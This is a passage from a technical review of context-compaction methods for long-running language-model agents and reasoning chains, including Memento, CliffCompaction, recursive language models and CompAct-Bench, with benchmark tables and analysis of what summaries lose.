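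Kontonis and colleagues trained models on 31,000 of the traces in two stages. The models first learned the format with everything visible, then trained with finished blocks hidden. As a control, the same models were trained on the same traces without blocks or summaries. The table shows average accuracy over 11 mathematics competitions and peak KV cache size.

| Model | Original accuracy | Control accuracy | Memento accuracy | Peak cache, control → Memento |
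|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.3% | 49.2% | 45.1% | 2.82 → 1.08 GB |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 14B | 55.1% | 51.4% | 48.7% | 3.48 → 1.25 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.7% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 4.51 → 1.74 GB |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 52.7% | 48.3% | 48.1% | 3.78 → 3.43 GB |

Much of the lost accuracy comes from the training data. QwQ-32B, which generated the traces, is older and often weaker at reasoning than the models trained on them, so even the control models got worse. Across mathematics, science and programming, Qwen3-32B with Memento averaged 3.5 points below the original model but only 1.7 below its control. For Qwen3-8B, the differences were 6.3 and 3.3 points.

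The peak cache shrank to between a half and a third of its size in the first three models. On one chip with 240 simultaneous requests, Qwen3-8B produced 1.75 times as many tokens per second. Olmo gained little because 24 of its 32 layers already attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. Memento can also increase total memory use when it makes a model write more. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-8B used 31,000 tokens instead of 10,000, and its total memory use over time doubled even though the peak was lower.

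The models had mostly become less consistent, but could still solve nearly all the same problems. With 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the problems solved with Memento and those solved by the original models overlapped by 96.4% on average. Reinforcement learning then raised Qwen3-8B's score on the competitions from 45.1% to 49.4%, about the same as its control's. But the control had no reinforcement learning, so the summaries may still reduce accuracy.

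### Information that is missing from the text

*Memento* keeps the internal states of its summaries, although restarting from the summary text alone would have been much easier to build. In a blog post on the project, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues explain that these states depend on the block that was in view when the model wrote the summary, so they may contain information that the words leave out.

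To test whether the states matter, Kontonis and colleagues ran the same Qwen3-8B model under two conditions. In the normal condition, the model kept the states it had computed with the block in view. In the other, it wrote each summary the same way, but the software then cleared the cache and recomputed it from the question and the summaries alone. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 66.1% in the normal condition and 50.8% in the other.

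This is a large loss, given that the wording of each summary stayed the same. But the model was trained only with the original states, so it had not learned to use recomputed ones. Its training also didn't penalize leaving information out of the text when the states could supply it. A model trained for restarts might write fuller summaries and lose less. The experiment shows that this model depends on the internal states, but how much a well-trained text-only method would lose is still unknown.

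In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of a reasoning trace. The passcode was not mentioned in the summaries. They then trained a small neural network to read the digits from the internal states of a summary. Random guessing would get 10% of digits right.

- **The passcode block's own summary.** The network recovered 65.2% of the digits in Qwen3-8B and 71.2% in Qwen3-32B.
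- **The next summary.** The model wrote this one after the software had deleted the passcode block, yet the network still recovered 26.7% and 23.0%.
- **The summary before the passcode.** Accuracy was at chance, as it should be.

For Qwen3-8B, these scores imply that the block's own summary carried at least 6.4 of the passcode's 16.6 bits and the next summary at least 0.8. These minimums come from Fano's inequality, which gives the least information that could produce a given accuracy. The next summary could get information about the passcode only by attending to the internal states of the summary before it.

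In a small four-layer transformer, the signal weakened with distance, with accuracy falling from 26.2% one block after the hidden digits to 21.4% after two and about 13% after seven. The leak hardly changed during training, even as the model's task accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so it appears to be a by-product of the architecture.

This weakening affects only the traces left in later summaries. The original summary's states stay in the cache, where every later token can attend to them directly. The channel is still unreliable for exact values, and a person reading the summaries can't see what it contains.

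### Excerpts from an agent's record

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, shorten the context of programming agents without having a model write anything. In the agents they measured, tool results made up 56% of the context and tool calls another 28%. The agent can usually recover such material by opening a file or running a command again. When the context reaches a set limit, a program therefore applies fixed rules:

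- It keeps the standing instructions, the task description and the most recent turns in full.
- It cuts each older piece of reasoning to 300 characters.
- It cuts each older tool call to about 150 characters, usually enough to show the command or file name.
- It keeps older tool results of up to 500 characters and deletes longer ones.
- It deletes whatever remains from the previous compaction.

Under the last rule, the program never compacts an earlier compaction. An excerpt disappears after one round, so its meaning can't drift over many. The agent can preserve something for longer only by mentioning it again in its own work or saving it to a file. The rule for reasoning keeps only the opening of a long passage, so it loses any conclusion at the end.

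Nguyen and colleagues describe this as trading recall for precision. The context keeps less information about the distant past, but what it keeps is accurate.

The tests used Kimi K2.6, an open model, on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Without compaction, it solved 59.2% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.40 per task. The table compares CliffCompaction with model-written summaries at three context limits.

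| Context limit | Summaries | CliffCompaction |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 58.4%, $0.24 | 61.4%, $0.24 |
| 16,000 tokens | 55.5%, $0.26 | 61.4%, $0.19 |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0%, $0.60 | 50.0%, $0.25 |

CliffCompaction's small lead over the full context is within the variation between runs. Its six-point lead over summaries at 16,000 tokens is more convincing, because the standard deviations there were only 1.3 and 0.6 points. With CliffCompaction in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, GLM 5.3 Flash solved 76.7% of the tasks in a later version of the benchmark, compared with 71.0% with the tool's own compaction at a similar context size.

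Most of the saving comes from the KV cache. Providers charge five to six times less for input whose internal states are already cached, but any change near the start of the context makes them recompute everything after it. CliffCompaction avoids this between compactions by leaving the existing context unchanged. A sliding window drops the oldest turn whenever it needs room, which forces recomputation each time. With Kimi K2.7 on SWE-bench Verified, the sliding window cost 9% more than no compaction.

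Agents also reread files more often after CliffCompaction than after summarization. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.7 with its full context made an average of 10.9 rereads per task. CliffCompaction added 5.0 and summaries added 2.4. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a visible gap prompts the agent to return to the source, while a plausible paraphrase discourages it from checking. A good summary would also reduce the need to reread, so the count alone can't confirm their explanation. The agent solved almost the same share of tasks with either method in this test, 71.3% with CliffCompaction and 70.3% with summaries.

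The longest runs were on KernelBench, where the agent repeatedly rewrites a program for a graphics chip to make it faster. A run can exceed a million tokens, which means seven or eight compactions at a limit of 128,000 tokens. The score is the average speedup over a standard implementation across 50 problems.

| Kimi K2.7 on KernelBench | Steps allowed | Speedup | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
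| No compaction | 200 | 1.30× | Not given |
| CliffCompaction | 200 | 2.23× | Not given |
| CliffCompaction | 400 | 3.58× | $8.32 |
| Summaries | 400 | 3.47× | $8.10 |
| Sliding window | 400 | 2.86× | $21.52 |

Without compaction, 98% of the runs filled the 256,000-token window before step 200, half of them by about step 99. Much of the improvement therefore comes from being able to continue after the window fills. CliffCompaction's lead over summaries is small, and Nguyen and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs for this test.

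KernelBench also does not penalize an agent for forgetting its best program, because the evaluation records the fastest correct program from any step. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind give one fixed objective at the start and let progress accumulate on disk, whereas users in real sessions add and change instructions that may exist only in the conversation.

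### What each method keeps and loses

| Method | What crosses a boundary | What disappears | What grows with the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delethink | The last *m* tokens, word for word | Older text that the model hasn't repeated, and all old internal states | Nothing |
| Memento | Every summary so far, with its original internal states | The text and states of finished blocks | The set of summaries |
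| CliffCompaction | Recent turns in full and excerpts from the work since the last compaction | Longer outputs, the rest of the reasoning, and everything from before the last compaction | Files on disk, if the agent writes them |

Losses can still compound when text is copied exactly. With contexts of 8,000 tokens and half of that carried over, a 10-million-token chain has about 2,500 boundaries. Delethink would have to restate an early result in every segment, and even with a 99.9% chance of success each time, the result would reach the end only about 8% of the time. A 200,000-token context with the same proportions would have 98 boundaries, and the result would reach the end about 91% of the time. Larger contexts therefore help Delethink both by carrying more text and by requiring fewer restatements.

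CliffCompaction has the same weakness with conclusions that exist only in the agent's reasoning. It works better for facts the agent can look up, because the original remains on disk after the excerpt is gone. This makes it better suited to programming than to long proofs, unless the agent also writes its intermediate results to a file.

In Memento, the model summarizes each block of reasoning once and never revises the summary, so a fact that enters a summary stays available for the rest of the run. But the context keeps growing. At 194 tokens of summary per 1,150 tokens of reasoning, the summaries would fill a 200,000-token window after about 1.2 million tokens of reasoning. A chain of 10 million tokens would need about 1.7 million tokens of summaries, more than a million-token window can hold. Longer blocks would slow this growth, because the trained models kept their summaries at a similar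 length however long the block was. The experiments stopped at 32,000 tokens, far too early to test whether a model can still find what it needs among thousands of old summaries.

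## Experiments with external notes and recursive calls

External notes keep the original material, including what a summary would permanently lose, but the model can still fail to look for it or find it. Storage that the model can write to also removes the fixed memory limit that Cui and colleagues proved for summarizing systems.

Suppose a later step needs a fact from the first segment. Let *a* be the probability that the model searches the store for a fact missing from its context, and *b* the probability that it then finds the right passage. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8, the model retrieves the missing fact 72% of the time, regardless of the number of boundaries. If the fact survives each summary with probability 0.98, it has a 36% chance of still being in the context after 51 boundaries. With both summaries and the store, the model has the fact in 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.72 of cases, or about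 82%. After 666 boundaries, the fact is almost never still in the context, but the model can still retrieve it from the store 72% of the time.

These numbers are illustrative, and *b* probably falls as the store grows. Retrieval failures also compound when a step depends on many stored facts. If each retrieval succeeds 72% of the time, a model would find all 20 facts that a proof needs only about once in 700 attempts.

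### Keeping the input outside the context

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, apply external storage to inputs that are too long to read at once. The harness starts a Python programming environment and stores the whole input there as a variable. The main run of the model, called the root, initially receives only a short description of the input, such as its length and its opening words. It then works in a loop:

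1. The root writes code that prints a passage, searches for a word or splits the text into pieces.
2. The environment runs the code and keeps all variables, but returns only a shortened version of any printed output to the root's context.
3. The code can also start fresh runs of a model on any piece of text and save their replies in variables.
4. The loop ends when the root marks a variable or a piece of its own text as the final answer.

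Many agents can delegate work to sub-agents, but they have to write out each assignment token by token. Here a few lines of code can start thousands of calls in a loop, and the root doesn't have to read the replies. The final answer can also be longer than the context window, because the code assembles it in a variable. According to the instructions for GPT-5, one sub-call can take about 500,000 characters, so about 80 calls could read an input of 10 million tokens.

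*Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already described a system in which one programming environment could start others for subtasks. The environments shared no variables, so the model had to pass information between them explicitly.

The root's context still fills up. If each turn adds *c* tokens to a window of *K* tokens, the root has at most *K*/*c* turns. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses a version that truncates the printed output of each code block at 20,000 characters, or about 5,000 tokens. If every turn added that much, a window of 272,000 tokens would be full after 54 turns. However, each turn can start any number of calls, and Zhang and colleagues note that the root's history could also be stored in a variable.

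They tested the method on several kinds of long input:

- **BrowseComp-Plus** has 150 research questions, here with 1,000 documents for each question. The documents total 6 to 11 million tokens and always include the ones needed for the answer.
- **OOLONG** has 50 tasks with inputs of about 131,000 tokens. The model has to classify nearly every entry by its meaning and combine the results.
- **OOLONG-Pairs** has 20 questions about inputs of about 32,000 tokens. The answer is a list that depends on nearly every pair of entries.

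The table shows scores and average costs per task with GPT-5. The recursive versions used the smaller GPT-5-mini for their sub-calls. OpenCode is a programming agent.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the input in its context | 0.0 | 44.0, $0.14 | 0.1, $0.16 |
| Compaction agent | 70.5, $0.57 | 46.0, $0.13 | 0.1, $0.13 |
| OpenCode with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
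| Input in a variable, no sub-calls | 88.0, $0.44 | 36.0, $0.37 | 43.9, $0.69 |
| Input in a variable, one level of sub-calls | 91.3, $0.99 | 56.0, $0.43 | 58.0, $0.33 |
| Input in a variable, three levels of sub-calls | 92.0, $0.51 | 58.0, $0.51 | 76.0, $0.39 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit into its context window. Most of the improvement came from storing the documents elsewhere and searching them. OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive method, and removing the recursive method's sub-calls lowered its score by only about three points.

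Sub-calls mattered more on OOLONG, where runs without them scored below plain GPT-5. In runs with the open model Qwen3-Coder, both versions had access to all the text, but only the version with sub-calls could interpret and classify the entries line by line. The other version relied on keywords, which are unreliable when an entry's category depends on its meaning.

Costs varied widely between runs. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median plain GPT-5 run, but a few very long runs raised the average. On BrowseComp-Plus, reading every document with GPT-5-mini would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 per question. The recursive method cost less because it narrowed its search before making calls.

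Recursion can also multiply mistakes. On questions about software repositories, Qwen3-Coder scored 66% without sub-calls and 56%, 54% and 44% with one, two and three levels of them. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and extra levels gave it more chances to make them. Without a warning in its instructions, it also started thousands of calls for simple tasks. Some models submitted their plan as the final answer. Scores for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rose by a median of 28% after it was trained on 1,000 of Qwen3-Coder's runs on unrelated tasks.

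### Why the compaction agent scored 70.5 and 0.1

Compaction works fairly well on BrowseComp-Plus because each answer depends on only a few documents. The agent has the question while it reads, so it can discard nearly everything else. To save money, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, write the summaries. A better summarizer might have reduced the gap between compaction's score of 70.5 and the recursive method's 91.3.

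Compaction is a bad fit for tasks like OOLONG-Pairs, where almost nothing in the input can be discarded. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, and a summary that dropped a tenth of the entries would lose about a fifth of the pairs.

But lost information can't explain the agent's score of 0.1. The inputs take up only 32,000 tokens of a 272,000-token window, so the agent probably never had to compact them, and plain GPT-5 also scored 0.1 with every line in view. The task is hard because the model has to classify all the entries, compare them and write out a long list. The recursive method can give the classification to sub-calls and use ordinary code to form the pairs.

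OOLONG's inputs also fit into the window, and the compaction agent scored about the same as plain GPT-5 on it, so BrowseComp-Plus is the clearest comparison between stored text and summaries. The software questions had inputs of up to 4.2 million tokens, and some also required compaction. On the software questions, the compaction agent scored 58% at $1.31 per question, and the recursive method with one level of sub-calls scored 62% at $0.11.

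### Branching into a subtask

In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) let an agent open a branch for a subtask and close it when the subtask is finished. The agent starts the branch with a written assignment and can still attend to the main thread's context while it works. When the agent returns, the harness removes everything it did in the branch and adds only its closing message to the main thread. PENCIL deletes finished thinking in a similar way, but in Context-Folding a branch can't open further branches.

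The agent can't reopen a closed branch, so the closing message works like a summary. The agent can still repeat a search or open a file again. The main advantage over ordinary compaction is that the agent removes its working material when a subtask ends rather than whenever the context window fills.

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, with reinforcement learning. They rewarded correct results and penalized failed tool calls, branches that strayed from their assignments, and most tokens in the main thread once it took up more than half of the window. They compared the agent with one that kept its full history and one that summarized whenever its window was full.

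| Agent | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, untrained | 327,000 | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Full history, final reward | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries, final reward | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Branches, untrained | 32,000 | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Branches, final reward | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Branches, final reward and penalties | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

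With the same kind of training, branching beat summarizing by 4.0 points on research questions and 1.4 on software faults. Adding the penalties raised branching's scores by another 5.3 and 1.6 points. Each research score is based on 150 questions and has a standard error of about four points, so the 4.0-point advantage over summarizing could be due to chance. The best branching agent also made nearly twice as many tool calls on the research questions as the trained agent with full history, so part of its lead may come from searching more.

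With the penalties, the main thread on research questions shrank to about 8,000 tokens, while the agent processed more than 100,000 in total. Training with the final reward alone had produced a main thread of about 22,000 tokens.

Sun and colleagues tested longer runs by combining up to 50 questions into one task. The agent used an average of 32.6 branches on the longest tasks, although it had trained with no more than ten. This shows that the agent can work through a long list of questions. But the questions were independent, so a poor closing message for one wouldn't affect the next, and the test doesn't show whether the agent can sustain a long chain of dependent steps.

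Sun and colleagues also trained an agent that could run several branches at once. It read 110 web pages per question, compared with 80 for the agent that ran one branch at a time, but its score of 61.3% was about the same. They suggest that these questions require following a lead in depth, which is harder to speed up with parallel work.

Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out another complication in training such agents in *FoldAct*: a summary changes what the agent will read later, so each change in how it summarizes also changes the situations it learns from. They therefore train summaries and actions with separate signals and encourage the agent to act as it would with its full context. Jiang and colleagues later used a similar comparison in RECAP.

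### Reopening compressed reasoning

*LightThinker++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps both a summary and the original of each reasoning step. When the model finishes a step, it uses a "commit" action to store the original outside its context and leave a summary in its place. An "expand" action restores the original, and "fold" replaces it with the summary again. In one arithmetic problem, the model had worked out that a boy owned two Lego sets, but the number was not reliably available after compression. The model expanded the earlier step, recovered the number and continued.

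This design allows a direct comparison between rereading and summarizing. Zhu and colleagues tested one version that could only commit, which made its compression irreversible, and another that could also reopen old steps. The table gives average accuracy on four question sets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. The models are versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B that had first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Their output in each round was limited either to a small fixed amount or to the space left in the context.

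| Model and output limit | Full reasoning | Summaries only | Summaries with reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, small limit | 59.6% | 53.6% | 60.0% |
| Qwen, all remaining space | 60.1% | 57.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama, small limit | 60.5% | 53.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama, all remaining space | 59.7% | 56.9% | 61.1% |

Reopening raised accuracy by 4 to 9 points, to the level of full reasoning or slightly above it. It also took little extra space. For Qwen with the small limit, peak context averaged 940 tokens, compared with 811 for summaries alone and 3,120 for full reasoning. The advantage may be smaller against a model trained from the start to write summaries it can never reopen, since that training would favor including every important value.

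The models also reopened old steps more often on harder questions. Expanding and folding made up 5.8% of Qwen's memory actions on general-knowledge questions and 21.5% on graduate-level science questions. Training encouraged reopening, because Zhu and colleagues kept only example runs that used all the memory actions and reached the right answer.

None of these runs came close to filling a modern context window. Even on the science questions, Qwen's full reasoning peaked at an average of about 5,800 tokens. With so few old steps, the model had little trouble finding the one it needed. As in Memento, the context also keeps growing because it retains every summary. Qwen's summaries of science reasoning were about one-fifteenth the length of the originals. At that rate, the summaries of a 10-million-token chain would take up about 670,000 tokens, and the model would have to choose which of thousands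 of steps to reopen.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to web research with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The ordinary agent's context grew to 100,000 tokens within 60 rounds, while the new agent's stayed between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens even past 80 rounds. They report that the share of questions answered correctly on the first attempt rose by an average of 4.4% across three benchmarks.

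### A fixed memory that the model rewrites

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and keeps none of the original text. Its model reads a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens, alongside the question and a memory of at most 1,024 tokens. After each chunk, the model writes a new memory that replaces the old one. When the document ends, it answers the question using only the memory.

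Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers on documents of about 60,000 tokens. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 81.3% of questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.9% on documents of 3.5 million tokens, which required about 700 rewrites. Without reinforcement learning, accuracy fell much more as the documents grew.

Important facts evidently survived many rewrites. If they were spread evenly through the document, each went through an average of about 350 rewrites. Even if forgetting caused the entire drop in accuracy, the model lost a needed fact in only about 1 in 3,000 rewrites. In another test, Yu and colleagues put half the key information at the start of the document and the other half at the end. Accuracy was no lower than with random placement, even at 448,000 tokens, where the early facts had to survive about 90 rewrites.

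This is much better than the survival rates in the earlier examples, but the task is also much easier. The question never changes, and most chunks contain nothing relevant, so the model can usually copy its memory with few changes. In a long chain of reasoning, new questions keep coming up, and a fixed memory can't supply a fact the model left out because it seemed unimportant at the time.

### People who passed on notes

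Researchers tried a similar handover with people before current language models existed. Ought, a research nonprofit, studied whether people could solve large problems by splitting them into small ones, an idea it called factored cognition. According to Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the organization built software called Mosaic that let people break questions into smaller ones and use pointers, which refer to a longer text without including it. The variable that holds a recursive language model's input serves the same purpose.

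Ought's relay-programming trials used puzzles in the style of Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. One puzzle asks for the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are cubes. Each participant could work for only ten minutes and then handed the problem on with written notes. Some participants spent their turns cleaning up earlier notes and setting out the next steps, and people who had only ten minutes each apparently could not solve some of the problems. These observations suggest that handovers hinder the work, but measuring how much would require a comparison with people who worked on the same problems without interruption.

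A puzzle that takes one person five hours would need at least 30 ten-minute turns. If every player after the first spends four minutes reading the notes, only six minutes of each turn remain for new work, and the puzzle needs 50 turns. If the notes take ten minutes to understand, the team makes no further progress, however many people join.

A restarted model also loses the earlier run's unwritten sense of which approaches looked promising, but in several ways its situation is easier:

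- **Reading.** A 5,000-token note takes up 2.5% of a 200,000-token window, while four minutes of reading takes up 40% of a ten-minute turn.
- **Length of a turn.** A 200,000-token segment can contain about 150,000 words of reasoning, far more than a person can write in ten minutes.
- **Similarity.** The next run has the same weights, so it has the same background knowledge and is likely to interpret an abbreviation as the previous run intended. A new person may know different methods.
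- **Practice.** Reinforcement learning can give a model thousands of handovers to learn from.

The relay is therefore closer to a model that restarts every few thousand tokens than to one that fills a large window. Disappointing results from people would not show that models must fail, because the time people spend reading could alone account for much of the difference. The trials are more informative about problems that require a worker to build up understanding before making any progress. If that understanding doesn't fit into the notes, each new worker has to rebuild it, and so does a model after each restart.

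### Reading more and reasoning for longer

Most of these experiments measure how well a model handles a long input. MemAgent's main results measure reading and remembering. The recursive method's results on BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG also come from long inputs, which a model can often divide into pieces and process in any order. An agent that reads 11 million tokens this way hasn't necessarily completed a long series of steps that each depend on earlier ones.

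Context-Folding comes closer to testing serial reasoning, because research and programming agents choose each action based on earlier results. But its agents can recover much of what they need from documents and files, so its scores are weak evidence about reasoning that leaves no such record. LightThinker++ tests reasoning in which steps depend on earlier ones, but mostly over a few thousand tokens.

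Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of long reasoning on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of difficult problems made up of interdependent subproblems. They compared GPT-5.2 alone with a recursive version that had one level of sub-calls, with and without hints on how to divide the problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
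|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the overall score rose, but scores in mathematics and computer science fell sharply. With hints, the model drew up a graph of the subproblems, used sub-calls to solve them and passed each result to the steps that depended on it. Its scores in those two fields then rose above those of GPT-5.2 alone. The model could evidently solve many of the subproblems but often failed to divide the problem well by itself. In open-ended research, dividing the problem is part of the work, and nobody can supply the hints in advance.

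The large gains in logic and chess may also have little to do with recursive calls. The recursive version could write and run Python programs, which can check moves or search through combinations without further reasoning by the model. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.2 with the programming environment but without sub-calls, so it can't separate the two effects. Storing values in variables does help with one problem of long reasoning, because the values stay exact however many calls use them. An unfinished argument is harder to store this way, and the next call has to work from whatever description the code passes to it.

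## Measurements of what compaction loses

An agent can lose a lot of information when its context is compacted and still finish its task by reopening files or repeating searches, so its final score is a poor measure of what the summary left out. Researchers have measured the losses more directly in two ways. They cut off successful runs partway and test whether the agent can still finish from a summary, and they check which facts and instructions the summaries still contain.

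### Interrupting runs that had succeeded

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web-research questions, 96 software faults and 25 office tasks. For each task, the researchers stopped one successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. A model condensed the history to about 10% of its length, and the agent continued from that summary. The agent also had the original task instructions word for word and its files as it had left them.

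Twelve models wrote summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 continued from all the summaries of research and software tasks, and GPT-5.5 Codex continued from all those of office work. The continuing agent could take only as many actions as the original run had needed from that point. If the original run took 40 actions and the researchers cut it off after 10, the agent had 30. Each model also had to revise its summary until it was close to a target length, so that it couldn't gain by writing more.

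The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed with summaries by seven of the twelve models.

| Model that wrote the summary | Research | Software | Office | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3 | 72.4 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
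| GLM 5.2 | 32.9 | 75.0 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6 | 67.7 | 8.0 | 46.0 |

The average over all twelve models was 56.7%. The 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst models don't overlap, but the top few are too close to rank reliably. The office scores are especially uncertain because they come from only 25 tasks.

The agent had already solved every task three times, and its success rate was 43 percentage points lower after compaction. Some of that drop probably comes from the limit on actions. Even with its full history, an agent that continued a second time from the same point would sometimes need more actions than the original run. If the number varies at random, this could happen up to half the time. More than 90% of the failed continuations ran out of actions. The benchmark has no control in which the agent keeps its full history under the same limit, so it is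 better for comparing summaries than for measuring the total loss from compaction.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only with summaries 10% as long as the original history. They also asked three models for summaries of other lengths, from 5% to 80%, and found that the models could not reliably write long ones. The office histories in that test averaged about 272,000 characters, and the typical summary was only 12 to 14% as long, or roughly 35,000 characters, whether the target was 20% or 80%. A harness with room for a larger carried state may therefore be unable to fill it just by asking for a longer summary, but it could copy passages from the history instead.

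### Progress in files and progress in the context

With summaries, moving the interruption from a quarter to three quarters of the way through lowered research accuracy from 52.9% to 34.6% but raised software accuracy from 64.0% to 86.1%. The histories grew in both cases, so their length can't explain the opposite effects.

To measure how much the summaries contributed, Chen and colleagues also had the agent continue without a summary. On software tasks, they ran this test twice, once with the files as the agent had left them and once with the original files. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

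| What the agent had | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, no summary | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Research, summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Software, original files, no summary | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Software, current files, no summary | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Software, current files and summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

In research tasks, the agent's progress existed only in its context. If it was interrupted without a summary, it had to start again, and later interruptions left it fewer actions to do so. Summaries added 26 to 27 points at every stage but recovered only part of what the agent had known.

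In software tasks, much of the progress was saved in the files. At the latest stage, an agent with no memory of the earlier work solved 71.9% of the tasks when it started from the current files and 15.6% when it started from the original ones. Adding a summary raised the success rate by another 14 percentage points, perhaps because it recorded which fixes had failed and what remained to do. At the earliest stage, when the agent had changed little, the summary made no clear difference.

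### Missing facts and false certainty

Chen and colleagues measured how often summaries omit facts an agent needs or change their meaning. GPT-5.6-Sol listed what the agent would need from each history, an average of 28 items, and then looked for each item in the summaries. It judged that the summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. The researchers checked some of these judgments by hand.

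Omissions and distortions led to different behavior. When a failed continuation started from a summary that omitted a critical fact, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Distorted goals or constraints raised the chance of acting on an unverified assumption by 10.5 points, and distorted facts raised it by 7.3. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that agents check when they see a gap but not when the wording is plausible.

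One common distortion was recording an unresolved guess as a settled conclusion. This occurred in 56.7% of failed continuations that stopped before the action limit and in 46.0% of those that reached it. These figures cover only failures, so they don't show how often agents succeeded despite the same error. The difference between the two groups is uncertain because few continuations stopped early.

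One research question shows how such an error develops. It asked for the name of a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name. Just before the interruption, the agent had found Emmanuel College in Australia, formed by a merger of two such schools in 1991, but Emmanuel is a Hebrew name. In the original run, the agent kept searching and eventually found Veritas College in South Africa, which fit the description.

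GLM 5.3 Flash put Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified" in its summary, and the agent submitted that wrong answer after using 2 of its 31 remaining actions. Kimi K3's summary mentioned that the name was Hebrew, so the agent rejected Emmanuel, but it later settled on another school that didn't fit. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, and neither of those two had settled on an answer. One of those agents succeeded by finding a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

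The summaries also described the place as a gold-rush town, though the question didn't mention a gold rush. The agent had introduced the idea in its own searches, and the summaries turned it into a condition the answer had to meet. The agent still had the original question word for word, but this didn't reliably correct the mistake.

A summary can also be more useful than the full history. In another research task, the agent had taken 145 actions and accumulated about 700,000 characters without finding a promising answer. Two early search results pointed to the solution, but the agent hadn't followed them up. GPT-5.6-Sol noticed the connection while summarizing the history and marked the answer as unconfirmed. The agent then verified it in three actions, whereas the original run had needed another 49. Most of the other summaries missed the connection but still led to shorter searches, apparently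 because a compact list of failed candidates was easier to work from.

### How often and by what method to compact

The software histories in CompAct-Bench averaged fewer than 9,000 tokens, so those agents would not normally have needed compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examines runs that average several hundred thousand tokens. It tests Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and changes only how the harness compacts the context.

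They used three benchmarks in which the agent works toward a fixed goal and saves its progress in files:

- **PaperBench** asks the agent to write code that reproduces the results of a machine-learning paper.
- **ProgramBench** asks it to rebuild a program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read.
- **PostTrainBench** gives it ten hours to improve a small language model with further training.

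The first experiment varied the number of tokens at which compaction begins, from 160,000 to 380,000. At 160,000, GPT-5.4 compacted an average of 15 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. At 380,000, the averages were 2.0 and 0.7. Neither model's scores changed measurably. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens, so they could have worked with far fewer compactions.

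GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, was more sensitive, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench with the lowest limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 tokens or more. Its scores began to fall after about eight compactions in a run, while GPT-5.4 showed no decline even after 16. GPT-5.4 may write better summaries, or it may have had more practice in training at continuing from them. Gemini compacted at most once per run on average, so its results are uninformative here.

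In the second experiment, the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens using one of five methods. Four of them modified the ordinary procedure, in which the agent summarizes its own history. The table gives PaperBench scores, which range from 0 to 1, only where a method clearly changed them.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
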